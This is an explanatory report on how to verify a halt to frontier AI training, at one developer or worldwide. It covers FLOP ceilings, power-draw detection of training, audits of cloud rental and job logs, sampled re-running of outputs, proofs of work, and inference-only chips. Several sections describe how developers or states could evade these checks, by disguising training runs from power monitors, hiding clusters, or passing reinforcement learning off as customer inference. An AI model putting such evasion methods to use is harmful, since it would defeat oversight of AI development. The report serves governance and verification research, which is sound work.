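# Verifying a training halt at one AI developer and verifying one worldwide

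## What has to be checked when one developer stops training, and when everyone does?

A training halt stops the training that would make frontier AI models more capable. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese companies. In the autumn of 2026, several heads of those companies called for slower development, and researchers published plans for stopping it. A halt could apply only to a company whose model has turned out to be dangerous, or to every developer in every country. In both cases someone has to check that the training has stopped, and the amount of work depends heavily on which kind of halt it is.

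This kind of checking is called verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification tools as anything that makes one party more confident that another is following the agreed rules, usually by detecting violations. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks AI's present course will most likely end in catastrophe.

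### How a frontier model is made

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of words of text through the model, which predicts each next token, or fragment of text. An algorithm measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, without changing the weights.

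Inference, pretraining and reinforcement learning share most of their arithmetic. For a standard model, inference takes about two operations per weight for each token. Pretraining takes about six, because the algorithm also has to work backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error. Reinforcement learning combines the two, since producing the attempts is inference and updating the weights is training. The same chips can therefore do all three, and MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work shows that an owner's claim to be using chips only for inference has to be checked. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote a proposal for "inference-only" chips, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training needs certain operations which a chip designer could restrict. The chips in today's large data centres have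 no such restriction.

Plans for a halt rely on two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total in a training run measures its size. For pretraining a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

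The other unit, the H100-equivalent, counts chips. AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip that went on sale in 2022) with the same computing power. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). The number of FLOP that chips perform depends on how long they run. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 100,000 H100s need about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and 100 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time.

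Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, four of which cap the size of a training run, at ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, sets the lowest. Inspectors enforcing the highest ceiling would look for enormous industrial sites, but under the lowest they would have to find hardware that fits in a room. The researchers behind the inference-only chips argue, in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, that going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. If they are right, a high ceiling might halt progress at the frontier for a while. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect a given dangerous capability to need less computing power as algorithms improve, in which case the ceiling would have to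 come down too.

### What starts a halt, and what it leaves running

A trigger is an agreed level of capability, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help, that starts the halt once a model reaches it. OpenAI acted on a similar worry in the summer of 2026, when it paused its largest training run for a few weeks because Astra had proved so good at hacking (80,000 Hours, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, 2026).

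The trigger concerns what a model can do, but the checks that follow mostly concern computers. A capability can't be seen until somebody tests the model, and a developer that is breaking a halt will not hand over the new model for testing. Outsiders also can't yet determine a model's abilities by examining its inner workings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls the present techniques inadequate for that. It recommends computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier training requires it and because it is physical, measurable and in few hands. Data and algorithms are harder to check because they fit on a small drive, and electricity is harder because it has countless other uses. Training compute is still an imperfect proxy for capability, as MIRI concedes, and a halt that relies on it will stop some harmless work and could miss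 some dangerous work.

A single-developer halt binds only the company whose model crossed the trigger, while a worldwide halt binds every developer in every country. Plan A in the scenario *AI 2040* is a worked-out example of a worldwide halt. As *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* describes it, the United States and China, and by extension everyone else, declare their computing infrastructure, and then the whole world temporarily pauses all new training runs. No government has adopted anything of the kind. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, report that Beijing rejected the idea of slowing down after American executives proposed it in September, and that President Trump had shown no interest either. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two governments did agree to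 discuss more modest measures in November, namely ways of testing models before release and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

Existing models may keep running under either kind of halt. 80,000 Hours points out that customers could keep using ChatGPT or Claude as before, and businesses could keep finding new uses for them. This makes a halt much easier to accept but harder to check. If every chip had to be shut down, an electricity meter would be nearly enough to verify the halt, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the fallback when other checks leave doubt. Under a training halt, data centers keep drawing power and chips once used for training can serve customers instead, so inspectors have to distinguish training from customers' use of existing models.

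Small training jobs, such as repairing a model already on sale, are also a grey area. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two ways to treat them. Inference-only verification establishes that the monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. Training verification allows some training and checks that it stays within agreed limits, which Lui thinks is arguably more technically demanding.

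### Four questions

Checking a halt comes down to these:

1. Whom does the halt bind?
2. Where are their chips?
3. What are those chips doing?
4. Are there chips that nobody has declared?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, shows why a list like this can be complete. In its scheme, everyone who owns or uses thousands of AI chips declares the chips and what they are used for. Someone who wants to cheat then has only four options. They can lie about a declared job, describe it truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks the rules, run an extra job on a declared cluster (a group of chips networked closely enough to work on one job), or run a job on an undeclared cluster. If inspectors can rule out all four, no large violation is possible.

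Baker and colleagues add a rule of thumb that bears directly on the choice between a narrow halt and a wide one. A rational cheat takes the route with the lowest chance of discovery, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the lowest of the separate chances:

P(detection) ≈ min(p₁, p₂, …)

Suppose inspectors would notice forbidden training on a declared cluster 95 times out of 100 but would find an undeclared cluster only 30 times out of 100. The scheme as a whole is then worth about 30%, and better monitoring of the declared clusters does nothing to raise it. (The formula ignores a cheat who spreads a job thinly over several routes.)

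A halt on one company binds a named firm. It certainly covers the firm's subsidiaries, but lawyers would have to decide whether it also covers a partner that holds a copy of the weights, or a new company set up by departing staff. The chips sit in data centres that the firm owns or rents, and its suppliers and landlords have records of them. Finding out what the chips are doing takes real effort, probably about as much per cluster as under a worldwide halt. The search for undeclared chips is narrower. Inspectors only have to check whether this firm has left a site or a rental contract off its list, because a secret cluster held by anyone else breaks no rule, however large it is.

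A worldwide halt requires all four answers for every developer. Baker and colleagues note that every state hosting large numbers of AI chips has to take part, since it could misuse the chips or rent them to someone else. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research institute Epoch AI, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Inspectors would have to locate these chips, track new ones from the factory, and check that no dangerous quantity was missing.

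Koopmanschap and Barten expect that last task to fail first as the ceiling on training comes down, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Under the weakest-link rule, this makes the difference between the two halts larger than a count of sites would suggest. A single-developer halt mostly avoids this check, but only because it covers less, and it doesn't reduce any danger from someone else's hidden cluster.

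### Who might be cheating

A halt is easiest to verify at a company that is subject to its own government's law. A regulator with the right powers can demand documents, enter buildings and compel staff to answer questions, and managers who lie risk prison. The power company and the chip seller answer to the same courts. MIRI remarks that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break laws, so some of the tools designed for treaties would be overkill. A company could still evade the halt, for example by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out.

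A halt is harder to verify when a government helps the company evade it. A government that could have forced the company to answer inspectors now has a reason to withhold the answers, perhaps because it wants its leading AI company to stay ahead. It can warn the company before a visit, lend it a state-owned cluster, or pressure employees not to talk. Foreign inspectors may not be able to tell whether the government is involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations, as a partial test. A government ought to notice a large violation on its own territory before outsiders do, so failing to report one would count against it.

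A state may also run the forbidden project itself. Scher and Thiergart take this as their main case and assume that the state may spend billions of dollars on AI and billions more on defeating the checks, and that its own engineers can handle the chips. Much of the evidence that could be used to convict a company loses its value against a state, which keeps the property records and runs the grid. Technical safeguards are also weaker. The UN board judges that confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run a test without seeing each other's secrets, is unlikely to be secure against everything states can do. Inefficiency is a poor deterrent too. Companies use a few giant data centres because that is cheap, but a state might accept the expense of spreading one training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart therefore want checks that make cheating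 orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long.

The adversary can matter as much as the number of sites, because it changes the work needed at every site. If the concern is that a company might cheat, readings from a cluster's power meter may be good enough once an auditor has compared them with the utility's bills. If a state might cheat, inspectors need to know who built the meter, who has handled it since, and whether a second cable bypasses it. Checking ten sites for cheating by a state could easily take more effort than checking a hundred for cheating by a company.

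The adversary that verification must guard against depends on who needs convincing as well as on the scope of the halt. An American developer is a company under domestic law if only an American regulator needs convincing. If the Chinese government also wants proof, perhaps as a condition for restraining its own companies, it must treat the same developer as a company that may have its government's help, and the American regulator's assurance will not be enough. Verifying a worldwide halt means dealing with all three adversaries at once.

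### What the other developers do meanwhile

Even if a halt at one developer is easy to check, it may protect for only a short time, because rivals go on training. Once any of them reaches the capability that set off the halt, the danger returns, this time at a company that no rule binds. Leicht, discussing a voluntary slowdown across the industry, thinks that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer stays out, and a single-developer halt leaves out all but one. How much protection it gives depends on the catch-up time, meaning how long a trailing developer needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. That could be long enough to be useful in some circumstances. Scher and Thiergart describe a case in which export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights keep the United States ahead. Its government could then control frontier development through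 domestic law, at least in the short term, without fearing that the same work was going on elsewhere.

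## How can a verifier tell that a known cluster is not training?

Chip-use verification means checking what known chips are doing, especially whether they are training. It is needed for both a halt at one developer and a worldwide halt. The methods range from shutting off the chips to re-running samples of a cluster's work. The more fine-grained methods disrupt customers less, but they rely on equipment that engineers are still developing.

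### Switching off and metering power

Shutting a cluster down completely is the crudest way to stop training and the easiest to verify. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, expects in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The centres could reopen once better tools were available. Until they reopened, customers would also lose access to existing models.

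A power meter can also help while the chips are on. The chips in a training run calculate at high power, wait while they exchange results, and start again about once a second, so the site's power demand rises and falls in a regular cycle. Customers' requests come and go at random and produce no such cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks the cycle even when its timing drifts, using a method borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. In simulated data centres, it caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter is outside the operator's control and needs to take only two readings a second.

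They also tried eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective concealed it in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests this disguise also forced the operator to use 93–267% more computing power to train an equally good model. A frontier run lasts months, which gives the verifier many more chances. (They aren't independent chances, since a disguise that works on Monday will probably work on Tuesday.)

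All of these results come from a model of a data centre, and nobody has yet repeated them at a real one. Other equipment with a similar cycle also sets off the detector, and the method is designed to detect only runs in which all the chips work in sync.

Sensors closer to the chip pick up a clearer signal. Kimpson and colleagues cite Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a fast current probe around a chip's supply cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues also cite Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier reads the chip's own activity counters. It scored 98.2%, but only 43–87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them, and the operator also controls the hardware that produces the readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures from outside the chip, comparing a declared job with the current that an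 Nvidia H200 draws.

Spotting a rhythm does not tell a verifier how much computation took place, and power is a poor guide to that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power draw as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r the energy each operation takes, and P₀ the overhead for cooling, idle circuits and the like. The verifier measures only P. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator chooses, so a single reading fits many different amounts of work.

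From this they derive the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading cannot exclude, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared number format. Based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, that share is 1.16 in the worst case, so the meter could miss more than a full machine's worth of extra work. The share can exceed 1 because some number formats run faster than the declared one. If the verifier can also re-run the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the share falls to 0.059.

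If the A100 result carried over to 100,000 H100s, even 5.9% of their peak capacity over 290 days would come to about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would fit under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it would be about 150 times a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. The 5.9% figure is a deliberately pessimistic bound, and an operator might not be able to reach it in practice.

### Limiting cluster size and networking

A verifier can also make training impractical instead of detecting it, because training requires racks to exchange far more data than serving customers does. In ordinary training every chip needs the latest changes to the weights, so the racks in a training cluster exchange roughly 400 gigabytes a second. Requests and answers from customer use are mostly text. Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed about 480 trillion tokens a month. For a rack of 100 H100-equivalents, that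 averages about 6,000 tokens, or about 25 kilobytes, a second.

Inspectors could cap the number of chips that share fast connections, remove the fast cables between racks, and fit devices that limit each rack to sending about 100 kilobytes a second. At that speed, a 10-gigabyte update takes 28 hours. A training run with 3,000 such updates, which is few for a frontier model, would take almost ten years.

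That calculation depends on developers continuing to train in the usual way. Published methods already train with much less communication and little loss of quality, and nobody knows how much further researchers could reduce it. A limit chosen for text would also cripple services that handle video. Still, a verifier can easily check that a cable is missing, and the limit is one of the few measures it could put in place quickly without stopping all service.

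### Reading the logs and the code

Once inspectors have checked the hardware against the declared list, they can read the records of what ran on it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a database in which a company enters every workload, with the GPU-hours it used (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), the type of chip, the user, the model and the purpose. One sample entry lists 96,000 GPU-hours of research on Nvidia GB200 chips and names a training script. An auditor can add up the entries, compare the total with the chips' capacity, and investigate any gap. The auditor can also read the code, since a training program calculates errors and updates weights, which a serving program doesn't need to do.

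In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls for third-party auditors to verify reports like these regularly. He argues that almost any restriction short of switching the chips off depends on verified reports, because a company can otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. But Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their own scheme too weak to verify a slowdown. They think that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if the company had strong reasons to mislead them.

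Logs and code also contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets, which matters most when the inspectors come from a rival country. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Without inspections, seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspections also gave opportunities for spying. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. The article predicts the same conflict over AI, where each additional assurance may reveal something of strategic value.

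Cryptographic attestation might ease the conflict, because the chip would sign a record of its use without disclosing the details of the training. But Kimpson and colleagues point out that the tamper-resistant monitoring this would require does not exist yet.

### Re-running a sample of the outputs

Another approach tries to account for nearly everything a cluster does by checking its outputs. It would work roughly like this:

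1. The developer declares the model and the software that the cluster runs, and gives the verifier a copy to keep in a secure facility.
2. The verifier fits network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, to the connections in and out of every server.
3. The verifier picks a random sample of the recorded requests and runs them through the declared model again, on separate hardware.
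4. If the new outputs match the recorded ones, the declared model produced them.
5. The verifier estimates how much computation and memory the declared work required, and compares this with what the servers have.
6. At regular intervals the verifier erases the servers' memory and lets the developer reload only the approved model.

The fifth step is needed because matching outputs prove only that the declared job ran, and the same chips might have had time left for something else. A proof of work addresses this by showing that the declared job took up nearly all the available computation. A proof of memory does something similar for storage. The servers fill their spare memory with random-looking data, and the verifier asks for pieces of it without warning. A server that had used the space for another model could not answer in time.

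Lui mentions zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative to re-running. These cryptographic proofs show that a computation was done correctly, without revealing the private data behind it. They are not yet dependable either, and Kimpson and colleagues cite research that found a way to pass one version with little effort.

Re-running every output would roughly double the computing bill, so the verifier has to choose a sample. Suppose the verifier re-runs a share q of the outputs, chosen at random, and v of the recorded outputs did not come from the declared model. The chance of picking at least one of them is

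P = 1 − (1 − q)^v

If the verifier re-runs 1% of outputs and 300 are false, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If it re-runs only 0.1%, it has the same chance when 3,000 are false. A large cluster can produce millions of outputs a day, so even a tiny sample would almost certainly include some false ones if the developer substituted them on a significant scale.

A mismatch can occur without cheating, because small differences in how chips carry out the arithmetic can change the text. Current prototypes have to tolerate mismatches in about 1% of outputs, so a sample of 10,000 honest outputs would contain around 100, give or take 10. A verifier would notice another 50 mismatches but not another 5. A larger sample helps only if the verifier knows the honest error rate very precisely, and that rate depends partly on equipment that the developer maintains. The precision of the re-run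 therefore limits this method more than the sample size does.

### Reinforcement learning and the margin of error

These checks work best against pretraining, which looks different from serving customers. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because most of its computation goes into producing and scoring attempts rather than updating the weights. The chips that produce the attempts also need little communication with one another. A cluster can therefore contribute much of the computation for a training run without doing the part that a verifier would recognise as training.

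*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes extra inference that improves a model's performance for customers from extra inference that forms part of a training programme inside the lab. The verifier therefore has to find out where the outputs went. As a stopgap, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a blunt rule requiring companies to spend all their computing power on external inference, meaning inference for outside customers. Auditors would then have to confirm that the customers were genuine, relying more on business records than on checks of the chips.

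Because so much of reinforcement learning passes for ordinary service, the checks have to leave very little room for error. With today's algorithms, any one of the following would probably slow training substantially:

- a proof of work or memory that accounts for more than 95% of computation
- memory wipes every few minutes
- re-running precise enough to leave less than 0.01% of output traffic unexplained

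The 95% reflects a guess that a country might have about 5% of its chips in undeclared sites. Once the slack in the declared clusters falls below that, reducing it further gains little. The wipes rely on slow connections. At 100 kilobytes a second, even a small model of 3 gigabytes needs more than eight hours to reach a server, so frequent wipes would erase it before it was complete. Reinforcement learning can do without many of its attempts, but published results already show some loss of quality when only one in sixteen remains. The 0.01% would leave one in ten thousand, far fewer than in any published result. Prototypes tolerate 1%, which is a hundred times too loose.

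No demonstration had reached any of these thresholds when they were proposed, though some work from the autumn of 2026 comes close in theory. Kimpson and colleagues derived a figure of 0.059 for hidden operations, which would leave about 94% of capacity accounted for. This figure requires the most favourable restrictions and assumes that the declared work really ran. Dean and Larsen hope for a 6% error, but that measures audit mistakes rather than hidden operations and rests on an argument about what auditors could achieve. Neither figure comes from a working cluster that passed the test, and on 1 December David (in Somerville) still described the technical tools as not ready to deploy.

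The thresholds could also change, because developers might find training methods that cope with slow connections or frequent wipes. This would probably take at least a year, but perhaps much less if AI systems were doing most of the research.

### The hardwired pause

Most of these checks would be unnecessary if the chips could not train. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause, which might last ten years. Two of them, Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian, explained it to Nautilus and made the case for it in Mint with a third author, the economist Barry Eichengreen.

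Factories would stop making training-capable chips, such as those Nvidia sells today, and make inference-only chips instead. As the new chips became plentiful, owners would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Some training-capable chips could remain in "scientific preserves" under international control, for research that is declared and open to view.

Neither the interview nor the op-ed lists the operations that an inference-only chip would lack, but the way training works suggests some candidates. A training chip has to carry errors backwards through the model, store the intermediate results this requires, write new weights, and exchange updates quickly with thousands of other chips. A designer could make any of these operations very slow, but would also have to show that programmers could not get around the restriction.

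The strictest design builds the weights of one approved model into the chip's circuits. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes such a chip to save energy. Fixed weights would also resolve much of the difficulty with reinforcement learning, because the chip could not produce attempts from a model that is still changing. According to Mint, model-specific chips already exist but have limited appeal because new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause would remove that drawback.

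A chip labeled an "inference chip" may still be able to train models. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes OpenAI's first custom inference chip, developed with Broadcom, as a design for running models efficiently, but that doesn't show that the chip can't train them. A verifier would need evidence about the design itself.

At the end of the phase-out, inspectors would no longer need to check what every cluster was doing and could concentrate on monitoring the chip factories, testing samples of new chips against the approved design, and watching the preserves. That would be much less work, but for the first few years verifiers would have to monitor the factories and also keep checking all the old chips, with tools that Fithian concedes are still in development.

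The saving also applies only to a worldwide halt, because stopping the world's production of training chips to restrain one company would make no sense. A regulator could limit the halted company's purchases to inference-only chips, but the company would still own the chips it bought earlier.

Anthropic has raised a general objection to any pause, which is that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and whoever continued in secret could inherit the lead (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026). In answer, Fithian told Nautilus that training Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be very hard to do while pretending that the chips were busy with something else. The authors accept that this is less reassuring over a decade, since more efficient training could be easier to hide.

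*Beyond Training* (2026) raises the separate problem that a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can show frontier-level abilities if its operator spends enough computing power on running it, for example by letting it reason at length or sampling many answers. Inference-only chips would make this cheaper. Holliday's proposal could partly address the problem, since the chips could block any model that had not passed agreed safety standards. For that to work, though, the safety tests would have to cover what the model could do with far more inference than it gets today.

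The paper answers the political objections with less confidence. States would be tempted to defect, but they would be in a repeated game, where they could lose more from the agreement's collapse than they gained in the short term. The paper acknowledges that American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience this requires. It also raises the concern that the companies whose models remained on sale could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stepped in.

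Lui cautions against putting most of the effort into inference-only verification, partly because it would not cover the small repair jobs that a halt might permit. Lui does not call the approach useless, however.

### What a verifier could use now

The table sorts the methods by how soon a verifier could rely on them. These judgements are rough, especially for methods that need more development.

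| Method | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Switching chips off, with meters and inspectors | Usable now |
| Counting chips and removing fast cables | Usable now; slows ordinary training, but not all training |
| Auditing logs and code | Usable now at a cooperative company; too weak alone against a determined cheat |
| Devices that limit each rack's data rate | Feasible with about a year's notice |
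| Detecting training from a site's power draw | Suitable meters exist; the method needs trials at real data centres |
| Re-running sampled outputs | Prototypes exist; they need to be about a hundred times more precise |
| Proof of work or memory | Probably practical; no robust demonstration at the 95% threshold |
| Memory wipes every few minutes | Perhaps impractical, since a wipe must reach more than 99.99% of a rack's memory |
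| Tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chip | Does not exist yet |
| Inference-only chips for every data centre | Years away, because factories must first replace the existing stock |

A domestic regulator could start with the first three rows by having one company shut down its largest training clusters, remove the fast cables from the rest, and open its logs to auditors. Two rival governments would have much less reason to trust the logs. If they wanted a halt this winter, they would probably have to switch off a large share of their chips and turn them back on as the other methods matured.

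## How would one developer's halt be checked when its computers are rented?

A leading AI developer owns few of the buildings its chips are in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good example. In October and November 2025, it and its suppliers announced these arrangements:

| Supplier | Arrangement | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Project Rainier, a cluster spread over several data centres and built for Anthropic | Nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips |
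| Google | Rented cloud capacity | Up to 1 million of Google's TPU chips, with more than 1 gigawatt due in 2026 |
| Microsoft | Rented cloud capacity | $30 billion of purchases, with an option on up to 1 gigawatt |
| Fluidstack | Data centres in Texas and New York, built for Anthropic | $50 billion of investment |

The announcements can't serve as an inventory today because they are a year old, mix working machines with plans, and use different units. At the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, a gigawatt supports about a million H100-equivalents. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Anthropic was using roughly 1.2 million in total at the end of 2025. A single new gigawatt contract can therefore nearly double the developer's computing power, and a list of sites can be badly out of date within months.

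Cloud companies also sell access to Claude to their own customers. The chips that serve these customers hold Anthropic's weights but may not appear in any lease to Anthropic. A regulator would probably want to list these chips separately and confirm that Anthropic's researchers can't send jobs to them.

### From the contract to the job

The regulator would start with financial records, because computing power on this scale costs billions of dollars a year. It would collect all the developer's contracts for computing power and compare them with invoices and bank payments. A payment without a contract suggests that the developer has left a rental off its list. The regulator would also need an explanation for any contract without a payment, although the reason may be innocent. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and an investor can supply computing power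 as credit instead of sending a bill.

Suppliers' accounts are a second source of evidence about the same deals. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes only as "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk says this is probably ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A regulator with legal powers could demand the customer's name.

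Next, the regulator needs each provider's allocation records, which list the chips assigned to each customer account, the building they are in, and the hours the customer had them. Providers need most of this for billing. The regulator should get the records directly from the provider, since a developer that wanted to hide a cluster could edit them before passing them on. The regulator then has to convert Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia chips into H100-equivalents, using one published conversion table for every provider.

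With both sets of records in hand, an auditor can compare the provider's account with the developer's job logs:

U = K − J − I

Here K is the number of chip-hours that the providers made available, J is the number in the developer's logs, and I is the number for which the provider can confirm that the chips stood idle. U is the number left unaccounted for, which will never be zero because machines fail and clocks disagree. Even the error of about 6% that Dean and Larsen hope for would amount to 72,000 of 1.2 million H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 13 months.

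A small U means that the two sets of records agree, but the logs could still misdescribe the jobs. Auditors therefore also need to be at the developer, where they can read the code and question the staff. Such embedded assessors already work inside some companies. Others should visit the providers and count racks. If one team does both kinds of inspection, it can trace a suspicious log entry to the machine on the same day.

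Finally, the regulator has to keep the list current. The developer could lease more chips through a subsidiary, or a contractor could rent them and do the work for it. The regulator could require providers to give notice before they start any large new lease to the developer, its affiliates or anyone working for it. Large leases tend to take a while to arrange, which would give the regulator time to object. ChinaTalk reports that in early November 2026 Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

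### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can do much of the checking without reading its customers' data. It knows who pays, which chips they use and for how long. It can usually also measure how much power the servers draw and how much data passes between them.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers are useful intermediaries for regulators. Providers could keep records of large customers, verify some of what those customers do, and cut off service to those who break the rules. The paper describes how providers can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to estimate how much computing a job used and to judge whether it was large-scale training or inference. Distinguishing training from inference this way is less reliable for reinforcement learning.

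How much a provider sees also depends on the lease. A customer that rents servers by the hour runs its jobs through the provider's software, which records them. A customer that leases a whole campus may install its own software, and the owner may then see little more than the electricity bill, the cooling system and the cabling plan. The largest clusters, which matter most for a halt, are likely to be on such campuses. A regulator would have to require the missing records as a term of the lease or collect them through its own auditors.

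A know-your-customer check requires the provider to establish who is really using its computers. Banks have similar duties and face the same difficulty, that the name on the account may belong to a company that exists only to hold the account. The provider therefore has to ask who owns the customer and whom the customer is working for. The check is narrower than usual for a halted developer, because the provider only has to judge whether the customer is connected with one named company, not whether the customer is dangerous.

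Providers may be reluctant to look for violations, because a provider that has invested in the developer, or depends on its rent, loses money if it reports one. Google's position is more unusual because it rents chips to Anthropic and also trains competing models, which gives it a commercial reason to report a violation by Anthropic. But if a single-developer halt led Anthropic to give up some of its capacity, Google could legally use those chips to train Gemini.

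### Allowing only outside customers

The records would be easier to check if the halted developer could use its chips for only one purpose. Under the external-inference rule that the AI Futures Project proposed as a stopgap in August 2026, that purpose would be serving outside customers. Any other chip would have to stand idle, so the developer's own researchers could not use it even for an experiment they described as harmless. Every entry in J in the equation above would have to be traceable to a paying customer.

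The group thinks interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers could be enough to verify this if the penalties were harsh. That's plausible for a large training run, since engineers at both the developer and the provider would have to maintain it for months, but less plausible for a small one that a few people could run. The group would still prefer to have auditors, with the same access as privileged employees, check that work logged as external inference really was for outsiders.

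It also admits several gaps:

- Before the halt begins, a company could generate large amounts of training data and store it for later.
- People could go on finding ways to run the existing models more efficiently.
- An outside firm could use the models to produce training data, or to make and score attempts at tasks, and send the results back.
- The company could keep the records of its customers' conversations and train on them afterwards.

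The proposal would ban the developer from buying AI-generated data from outside firms and from training on customer data, including stored conversations. Auditors could look for the purchases among the same payments that reveal leases. But a friendly firm might send the data for free, or wait until the halt had ended. The ban on training with customer data is even harder to verify in advance, because the developer would break it only when training resumed.

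Stockpiled data is less of a problem if the purpose is only to stop training now, because the data doesn't change a model's weights until somebody runs the training program. The developer could still use it to move faster when the halt ended. Better efficiency matters sooner, since an existing model can solve harder problems when each step of its reasoning takes less compute.

Such a strict halt would also prevent the developer from using its own chips to look for faults in the model that set off the halt. The AI Futures Project would like to allow safety research, but it warns that auditors would find it hard to distinguish from work that makes models more capable. One workaround might be to reserve a small, separate cluster for repairs and have the auditors approve each job.

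The group thinks embedded auditors backed by the government would be enough to check American companies. It also suggests software that proves what a chip is running, which a company would find hard to defeat without tampering with the hardware. Renting may make such tampering harder, because a developer could only get to a server in Amazon's building if Amazon's staff let it in or didn't notice.

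### The American rule on rented chips

The United States has recently begun to regulate access to rented chips, though its target is Chinese companies, not a halted developer. Since October 2023, American rules had barred exporters from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rules did not expressly address renting. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they apparently could use them in Malaysia or Singapore and receive the results over the internet.

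ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power. Among clusters suitable for training the most advanced models, the share is a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative, and in April it had put the rented share of the total at more than a third. Such a large revision shows how little outsiders can establish without the providers' records. The rented capacity seems to be concentrated in a few places. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

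*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers American export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power", directly or indirectly, to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China.

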